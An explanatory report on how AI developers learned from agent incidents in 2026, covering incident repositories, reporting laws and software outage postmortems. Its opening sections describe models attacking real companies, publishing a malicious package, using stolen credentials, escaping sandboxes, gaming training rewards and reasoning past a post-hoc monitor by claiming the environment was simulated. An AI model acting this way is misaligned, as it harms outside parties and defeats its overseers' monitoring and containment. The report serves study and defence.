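- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.
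- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### What Anthropic had been protecting

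No incident prompted Anthropic's main security effort of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in early April the security team judged the company's exposure to be growing faster than its defences. Its newest model was a likely target for well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older safeguards did not suit. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also kept expanding its monitoring of internal coding agents.

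That is closer to hazard-driven than to incident-driven design, but it left a large gap. Anthropic wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. The company watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Containment depended largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

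The gap probably arose because the April effort focused on protecting Anthropic itself. Most of the listed measures defend the company's own models, customer data and infrastructure. A partner's exercise with fictional targets contained nothing worth stealing, and Anthropic later acknowledged that such an exercise "may appear to be low-risk". Someone looking for ways outsiders could harm the company would overlook it, but might have noticed it if they had looked for ways the company's agents could harm outsiders. So the evaluation incidents are evidence that the hazard analysis was too narrow, as well as evidence against relying on past incidents.

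Anthropic had also acted on small warning signs in training. In February, staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that hadn't mentioned one. It was also adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments (the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning) that had taught the model these habits. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repair.

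Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, and an experiment gives that view some support. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating had been rewarded or could have been. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and third-party systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment favours the common cause hypothesis, since faults that produce minor cheating also produced serious attacks. But another language model simulated every tool the test subject used, and training on 80 environments known to be bad exposes a model to such faults much more than ordinary training would.

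During the same clean-up, human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags from the automated monitors as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't link any particular dismissal to a break-in, although it thinks flaws in training may have contributed to the incidents.

Anthropic had already described milder forms of this behaviour in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. Claude Fable 5 had persuaded itself to fix prices in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic calls the break-ins more severe cases of known problems. But it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation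 with signs of reality.

Learning from incidents worked reasonably well where Anthropic was paying attention, but the company missed a familiar behaviour in a setting it had not treated as dangerous.

### Searching for incidents that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs found three incidents within a day. They spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500. But the AI agents that Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found those transcripts, which included the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

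The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

The result is reassuring about agents attacking outside systems over the internet, but much less so about harm that leaves no web address in the transcript. Finding the four known cases again is a useful but limited check on the method, because its designers already knew what those cases looked like. The 481 million transcripts also can't be used as the denominator of a failure rate, since most came from settings where a break-in was unlikely.

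The January case happened before the February rollback and the April hardening, but it went unnoticed for about seven months. If someone had read the transcript at the time, Anthropic would have begun its security effort with an example of the failure that the effort missed. Milder evidence was also available, but staff looked for it only after the severe failures. They then checked recent internal evaluations and found near misses in which models had used various sandbox misconfigurations without compromising anything outside.

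### A changed diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the company took those statements more or less at face value. It expressed "cautious optimism" because its most recent model had stopped by itself.

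By the time of the alignment assessment, Anthropic had changed its view. It had rerun the models from points partway through the recorded incidents, with edited evidence. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown individual pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue, and that it had shown both biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

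In most of the reruns, the internal research model that had stopped in the real incident kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance. By contrast, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have helped considerably with that model. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and did not find one.

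The operational diagnosis from July was incomplete but not wrong. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended. But an unintended connection can't explain the UK institute's case, where the testers had provided internet access on purpose. A company that accepted only the July diagnosis would have sealed its sandboxes and still been exposed to failures like the UK institute's.

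### Would better monitoring have caught them?

Both companies ran their current monitors over records of the incidents. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, catch these behaviours reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents. The permission classifier in its coding agent would have blocked two. (Anthropic has not yet studied the January case in the same depth.)

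A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards caught every incident except the most worrying one, which involved Mythos 5. It missed that one because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Two layers of defence protect much less than they appear to if the same argument can defeat both, and this can happen when a monitor relies on the agent's own account of its situation.

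OpenAI found that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after the incident, so the test measures how well the system recognises a failure its designers have already studied. It could do considerably worse on an unfamiliar one. A day's warning would also have come later than the alert of 27 June, which reached staff two weeks before the breach and didn't lead them to stop the run. OpenAI's decision after that alert was at least as serious a weakness as its detection.

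Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The drop is large, though Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually bad, which makes any successor look good. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the test can't show what they would do on a real network. Even on a favourable reading, 30% is far too high for a company to rely on a model's restraint instead of containment.

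### What the companies changed

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its partners' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August, awaiting manual review. Earlier that month, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The pauses are hard to reconcile with that argument.

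OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any such training run on its most advanced models continues.

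The main lasting controls differ in how much they depend on the next failure resembling the last one:

| Control | Gap it addresses | Would it help if an agent took a new route? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no package service in research sandboxes | Agents used the service as an exit and a message board | No, it closes one route |
| OpenAI: virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation | One compromised service led to the internet | Often, because one flaw should no longer be enough |
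| OpenAI: chain-of-thought monitoring of training and evaluations for its stronger models | No such monitoring of these evaluations | Yes, if the reasoning reveals the problem |
| OpenAI: pause after a severe alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Staff let the June run continue | Yes, for anything that triggers an alert |
| Anthropic: classifier that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access, then ends the task | Review of samples after the event | Often, but only within the environments it covers |
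| Anthropic: rules for outside evaluators | Open connection, unclear limits, tasks with no solution | Yes, if evaluators follow them |
| Anthropic: pre-release tests based on the incidents | No earlier test combined these conditions | Perhaps not, since the tests resemble the last failure |

Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators should run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor every run live. Prompts should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. The check for solvable tasks is probably the most general of these rules. Agents with impossible tasks drove the Hugging Face attack, and two of Anthropic's models turned to the internet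 after failing to reach their intended targets.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule also requires somebody to justify continuing a run after a severe alert, whereas in June a run continued unless somebody could justify stopping it. Anthropic is making a similar change by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag on a training environment. Both changes should help with failures nobody has yet imagined, provided a monitor flags something. They will also stop more harmless work, which gives staff a reason to relax them later.

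### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI's new controls failed to contain a model within a month of its August report. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment and reached the internet, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

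Detection took minutes this time, whereas in July the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. However, the isolation was still incomplete, and the shutdown did not work when staff needed it. Nobody had learned in the summer whether OpenAI could halt a run automatically, because the response had broken down at earlier steps. The lessons of that incident improved detection, which had visibly failed, but left a fault in the shutdown.

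OpenAI's later measures are more general. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes offline training environments and the use of the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. The weaknesses they found included ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and means of communicating between isolated tasks. These closely resemble what the agents did in July, but this time they came to light because OpenAI was looking for them.

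OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place offline, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a halt order cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds. Training offline guards against escapes that need an internet connection, including those that exploit undiscovered flaws. The automatic stop and the halt order respond directly to what went wrong on 20 September, but they would work just as well after an escape by another route.

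Outside checks on these remedies are still limited. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address an incident's root causes. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation excluded the safeguards and the remedies. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR wider access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

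Isolation also can't protect agents that need the internet, including many that customers use. The UK institute's test needed internet access too. Anthropic now says that when an evaluation of an unreleased model requires a connection, it will work with the evaluator to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope.

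## AI incident repositories: what they record and what they leave out

Public incident repositories, such as the AI Incident Database, let organisations look up how AI systems have failed elsewhere so that they can avoid similar mistakes. How useful a repository is for choosing deployment controls depends on which failures it records and how much each entry explains.

### How the general repositories collect events

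According to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, its compilers began by reading promising links from the first three pages of Google results and left out cases that were hypothetical or academic, or that had done no real harm. Anyone can now submit a news story or document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. By September 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

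*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' main test, which is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An entry contains a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. For agents, editors should also describe the authority the agent exercised, such as deleting files or starting a payment. This can be much less than the authority it held. An entry on PocketOS could correctly record that an agent deleted a storage volume without mentioning what else its token allowed.

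The guide's rule on near misses also limits what anyone can learn about controls. If a robot moves dangerously, the event counts as near harm when a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked. The rule is sensible for an archive of harm, but it excludes most of the cases in which a control worked, so nobody can use the archive to compare those controls with ones that failed.

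According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a commercial service that groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events. Language models then identify the AI incidents and hazards, and use three articles from leading outlets to summarize each one and classify its harm type and severity. The system adds further articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones will probably appear as separate events. A good diagnosis often takes longer, so the most informative account of a failure may never be added to its original record.

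Kumar and colleagues compare these two repositories with two others. AIAAIC is a hand-curated collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, sorted by risk, harm, sector, system and governance. The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, domain and severity, so agreement between the tracker and the database is not independent confirmation.

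None of the four requires editors to record an agent's permissions, what triggered the failure and how the safeguards performed, although the AI Incident Database has optional labels for autonomy and causes. One reason is that these repositories also cover deepfakes and car crashes, for which a field about credentials would usually be empty. Another reason, which is harder to fix, is that public sources rarely contain the information, as Kumar and colleagues found when they built a repository designed to record it.

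### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, records how agents failed and what harm followed. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record has a source that the researchers retrieved and a supporting verbatim quotation. They kept another 52 leads out of the statistics because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

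The coders recorded an event's outcome, its cause and how it became public separately. They distinguished realized from demonstrated harm when coding the outcome. For the cause, they noted whether the agent acted (380 records), an AI system was the target (69) or a person acted on an AI system's output (36). In the other two records, someone had only got a response from a model. Other fields cover the trigger, the agent's autonomy and tools, and any safeguards. The coders entered a point as unknown if the source didn't settle it.

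One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records. The checker could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people working independently would agree. The coders also marked 113 records where it was debatable who or what had acted.

Whether a record shows realized harm depends largely on how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realized harm |
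|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure, in which someone reports a flaw so that the vendor can fix it | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

This pattern is unsurprising because accidents usually become public when somebody suffers a loss, whereas researchers who demonstrate an attack try not to hurt anyone. The low numbers for disclosures and demonstrations don't show that the flaws were harmless. Some may have caused no losses because the vendor fixed them in time, which would mean that looking for hazards before an incident worked.

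### Why 24% is not a failure rate

In 336 of the records, the agent was a generative AI system and it acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. The 24% is a share of published events, so it isn't an estimate of how often agent failures, let alone deployments, end in harm. Nobody knows how many agent runs took place without a published event. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 19% even if no agent had become safer.

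The share of records that involve realized harm depends heavily on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realized harm. Leaving out that site raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The same problem weakens the evidence for permission prompts. Realized harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that needed a person's approval and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 23 of the 25 approval records are disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if each level of autonomy had the same mix of routes to publication, the gap nearly disappeared, at 41% and 45%. Even these figures are uncertain, because there are so few real incidents involving approval.

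For anyone choosing deployment controls, the registry's biggest weakness is missing information. In 390 of the 487 records, the source doesn't describe how any control performed. As with case reports, sources seldom cover controls that held, and a victim may not know which controls existed. The coders rightly mark these cases as unknown rather than treating the missing information as proof that there was no control. The registry also has a field for the agent's access to tools, but it is unknown in all 487 records.

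Readers can't reliably identify severe failures from the registry either. Too few sources state the financial loss or whether the harm was reversible, and an attack campaign counts as one record whether it had one victim or thousands. Researchers would have to work out which incidents were severe before they could check whether smaller ones came first.

Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer sells agent-security products, which could affect what they collected and how they labelled it. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the dataset. A security vendor benefits when agents look dangerous, yet the researchers argue at length against reading their harm figures as evidence of that danger. Their argument is more reassuring about the analysis than about the choice of events.

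### The evidence that stays private

Ezell and colleagues list information that investigators need but public reports lack. Activity logs would show the prompts, the material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation would show recent changes to the model or to the code around it. Investigators would also need to know what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it and which errors it returned.

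Without enough detail, a repository can group failures that need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One happened after the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and the other after it misidentified a stop sign, but a classification could list both as collisions with the same technical cause. Someone might then assume that a fix for the first would prevent the second.

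AI developers also keep some of the evidence only briefly, or not at all. In 2025, Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. Short retention protects privacy, but it makes slow failures hard to explain. If an agent alters supplier records for six months before anyone notices, the log of the session in which it started may already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an agent does riskier work such as making financial decisions. Public reports could then contain redacted extracts, and investigators could ask for the rest.

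### Published attacks and actual harm

Wang and colleagues compiled another catalogue in 2026 for ROGUE-AI, their system for rebuilding reported incidents as experiments. AI agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and checked each of the 253 they found against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records contradicted their sources. In one, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

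Of the 244 incidents that passed this check, 199 were eligible for the experiments, mainly because an action the agent chose had caused the harm. They fall into 38 classes, each a combination of a setting and a root cause. The largest class, with 27 incidents, is prompt injection against coding agents, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Fourteen classes contain a single incident.

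The causes of actual harm barely overlap with the attacks that researchers demonstrate:

| Type of evidence | Incidents | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| Attack demonstrated on a shipped product | 89 | 88 | 76 |

The remaining 38 incidents came from developers' evaluations (28) and from threat reports about attack campaigns (10). In the wild, agents most often acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or payment amount (23 incidents), or took a high-impact step that a human process would have checked (21). Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents.

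A team that based its priorities on published attacks would spend most of its effort defending against hostile instructions. A filter for such instructions would not stop an agent from emptying the production database because the tests share it. Benchmarks can encourage the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case involved an attacker. A sensible first step is to check what an agent could delete, publish or spend by accident, and to remove any access it doesn't need, which also limits what an attacker can do with the agent.

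The figure of 62 attacker-free incidents out of 72 needs some caution, because the share is much lower in the Agent Incident Registry. Of the registry's 81 records of realized harm by generative agents, 34 were safety failures without an attacker and 44 were attacks in the wild. The registry goes back to 2022 and includes misuse, while Wang and colleagues start in 2025, count attack campaigns from threat reports separately and exclude agents with malicious owners. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents, its labels differed in six cases on whether there had been an attacker. Accidents clearly account for a large part of the known harm, but their exact share depends on which incidents are counted and how they are labelled.

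Attacks also deserve attention even though few have caused known harm. In 44 of the 76 demonstrated prompt injections, the agent disclosed data. Owners are less likely to notice copied data than deleted data, so public records may most understate the attacks whose harm is hardest to reverse.

### Were 40 of 52 incidents preventable?

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 public incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that a working control of an existing type, such as a permission gate, output filter, sandbox or monitor, could have fully prevented 40 of them and partly mitigated another 11. They classed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, CICERO, as mainly a problem with the system's internal goals.

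Each judgment is plausible, but the total overstates what controls would achieve in practice, because the coders knew how each incident ended. Anyone who has read about the Replit deletion can see that separate databases would have prevented it. Before July 2025, a team would have had to pick that precaution out of many others and decide it was worth the trouble. Atherton and McGregor warn editors about this hindsight bias, which makes a risk seem to have been obvious all along.

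The estimate also assumes that the control works and is turned on. In principle, controls could have prevented or limited OpenAI's incidents of July and September 2026, but the company had not applied its monitoring in the July incident, and its automatic shutdown failed in the September one.

The coding also leaves out the harmless work that each control would have blocked. A rule that a person must approve every command could prevent almost anything in theory, but it would also delay much routine work. The survey also covers systems other than agents, and its first case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016.

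Ng and colleagues were arguing for these controls, and they present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each incident. A fairer test would fix a list of controls on a set date, apply it to later incidents, and count both the harm it stopped and the legitimate actions it blocked. Controlled replications come closer to this test by running agents with and without a defence.

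Most publicly known failures seem to have been preventable with controls that had already been invented. This fits the hypothesis that people discount causes they could have addressed. We can't infer anything from it about severe failures that have never happened or never become public.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could reduce some of these biases, because companies would no longer choose which failures to disclose. But the main European and Californian rules mostly cover serious harm.

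Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to report any "serious incident" to the authorities. The Act defines this as an incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

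Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those duties apply.

The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report incidents. Ezell and colleagues describe a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which asked developers to reconstruct the chain of events and analyze the root cause as far as they could. These reports would fill many of the gaps in news coverage, but they would go to the authorities, not the public.

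California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. As enacted, the law recognises four kinds of incident:

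- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm, where the law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
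- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can include an event that harmed nobody, so nearly all near misses fall below both laws' thresholds. The deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS would almost certainly fall below them too, because coding assistants are not among the AI Act's listed high-risk uses and nobody was injured or lost anything close to $1 billion. It is less clear whether SB 53 would require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. The known damage was far below the catastrophic level, so the answer would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the sense the law intends.

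High thresholds make sense because regulators can't investigate every deleted database table, and too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. But *AI Incident Collection*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends collecting both frequent small problems and rare severe ones. A regulator that receives only severe cases can't tell whether smaller problems came first, or whether fixing them would have helped.

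### The filters between an event and the record

Publicity strongly influences what enters a repository. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harm inside private organisations and harm that occurs through routine administration. News coverage of a harm can also fade while the harm continues. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, found that some themes were receiving a growing share of coverage while others were declining or fluctuating.

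The number of incidents recorded for a company also depends on how much it publishes, not only on how its agents behave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards.

METR notes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But if an agent had hidden the evidence, its case would probably not be on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) consider current incident monitoring ineffective at finding AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals. They propose looking for signs of such behaviour in publicly available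 material instead.

A spectacular disaster would pass most of these filters easily. Severe harm is more likely to drop out when it is quiet, gradual or deliberately hidden:

| Condition for entering the record | Severe or slow harm that may drop out |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | Theft of data that leaves the original intact; gradual corruption of records |
| Someone connects it to an agent | Fraud through a valid account; losses that a company attributes to staff error |
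| Someone who knows about it discloses it | Failures inside private companies; near misses that could have been disastrous |
| A journalist, researcher or editor finds the account | Harm to small organisations or in countries with little press coverage |
| The account describes a specific event | Small harms spread over many people, which the AI Incident Database files as an "issue" unless someone can identify individual events |
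| The event meets the repository's definition of harm | Dangerous actions that a built-in safeguard stopped; serious flaws that nobody has exploited |
| The event meets a legal threshold, for mandatory reports | Repeated moderate losses that never add up to one reportable incident |
| Evidence survives until someone investigates | The causes of slow failures, if the early logs have expired |

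## Software outage postmortems: how well fixes from past failures prevent new ones

Companies that run websites and cloud services were adding controls after outages and writing down why long before anyone deployed AI agents. Researchers have studied hundreds of these outages, which together provide a much larger test of designing controls in response to incidents than the few published agent cases.

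### How a postmortem should lead to a fix

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, list action items in each postmortem. These are the follow-up actions that should prevent a repeat (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, *Postmortem Action Items*, 2017). Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to decide before any incident which kinds will require a postmortem, and to review every draft, since an unreviewed one "might as well never have existed". Finished postmortems go into a shared collection so that other teams can learn from them.

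Google's postmortems are blameless, which means the writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted reasonably on what they knew. This gives people less reason to hide mistakes and encourages teams to look for causes beyond individual error. If an engineer typed a destructive command, for example, the team has to ask why the system accepted it.

Action items can easily stall. Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces an invented postmortem from Google, in which a Shakespeare search service fails for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet. The postmortem's status is "Complete, action items in progress", which means the team had finished the document but not the repairs.

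Google says that, in its experience, blameless postmortems make systems more reliable. It may well be right, but this kind of experience can't separate the effect of postmortems from the effect of Google's money and staff.

### Severe outages that begin with ordinary errors

Small errors, such as a lost connection, are constant in software, so programmers write error handlers, short pieces of code that control what the program does next. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied how such errors grow into outages. They randomly sampled 198 failures from the more serious entries in the bug trackers of five systems that store or process data across many machines. Two people analysed each failure separately before agreeing on an account, and the team reproduced 73 of them. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic because they cut off all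 or most users or lost most of their data.

In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly:

| Fault | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | An automatic check of the code |
| The handler covered too many kinds of error and shut down the whole cluster | 8% | An automatic check of the code |
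| The programmer had left the handler unfinished | 2% | An automatic check of the code |
| The handler was wrong for that particular system | 23% | Running the handler once in a test |
| The developers had not foreseen the situation | 34% | Detailed knowledge of the system |
| Something other than error handling | 8% | Varies |

Simple tests could therefore have caught 58% of them. One unfinished handler brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. The unforeseen situations were harder to catch. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported almost every block of data it read as corrupt. The central server accepted these reports and marked the blocks as lost for everyone.

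Yuan and colleagues also looked for simple faults that had not yet caused outages. They wrote a program that checks for the three simplest mistakes and ran it on nine systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, along with 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems the team reported. Nobody knows how many would have led to outages, but engineers could evidently find them without waiting for an outage.

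Only 25% of the less severe failures involved bad error handling, so a team that ranked causes by how often they appeared in those failures would have given too little attention to the main danger. Still, 25% of 150 failures is about 38, nearly as many as the 44 catastrophic failures that involved bad error handling, so the team had enough cases to find the problem. Some of the difference is also to be expected, because good error handling keeps errors small.

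These results fit the hypothesis that people discount causes they could have addressed. One developer told Yuan and colleagues, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception", and they think developers often recognise that error handling matters only after a serious failure.

The 92% is probably not typical of all software. HBase alone accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, and bug trackers leave out many configuration mistakes. In an older study of an IBM operating system, which Yuan and colleagues cite, faulty error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact ones. Faulty recovery was again more common among the severe failures, but by a much smaller margin.

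### Safeguards that make an outage worse

Large services keep spare machines, power supplies and copies of data, yet they still go down. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) examines the causes, using 1,247 news stories and postmortems about 597 outages at 32 services between 2009 and 2015.

Spare equipment helps only if the software detects the fault, switches over correctly and has a working backup. Each step failed in some outages. Backup generators did not start, and redundant servers crashed together because they ran the same faulty code. In 2013, connections to many Microsoft storage servers broke at once because the certificates that servers use to prove their identity had expired.

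Recovery can also cause the overload it is meant to relieve. When Facebook's software detected a configuration error in 2010, an automatic repair made its servers query a database. The queries overwhelmed the database, and when they failed, the servers sent more.

A failure is metastable if it continues after its trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and observed that the root cause is often a feature that improves efficiency or reliability. Retries are a typical example. Resending a lost request usually helps, but if a busy server answers too slowly, thousands of clients resend at once and slow it further.

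Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a condition that rules out such a failure. Let C be the load a system can normally handle. Let w₁ be the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the incoming load, and w₂ the largest factor by which it can divide the system's capacity. The system will recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

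C / (w₁ × w₂).

If each request can be retried at most twice, the load can triple, so w₁ is 3. A service that can handle 3,000 requests a second is then safe below 1,000, as long as its capacity does not also shrink. If clients can retry forever, no load is safe. Operators usually run well above the safe level because idle machines cost money.

A slightly longer disruption can turn a brief slowdown into a lasting outage. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues reduced a database's computing power for ten seconds. Clients kept resending requests, and the database could not recover even after its full power returned. Useful work fell by about 90%. When the reduction lasted only nine seconds, the database recovered by itself.

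A near miss and a severe outage had the same cause, which is good evidence for the common cause hypothesis. But an engineer who investigated the nine-second slowdown would have to notice the feedback loop as well as the loss of computing power. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues, who advise fixing the loop because many different triggers can start the same failure.

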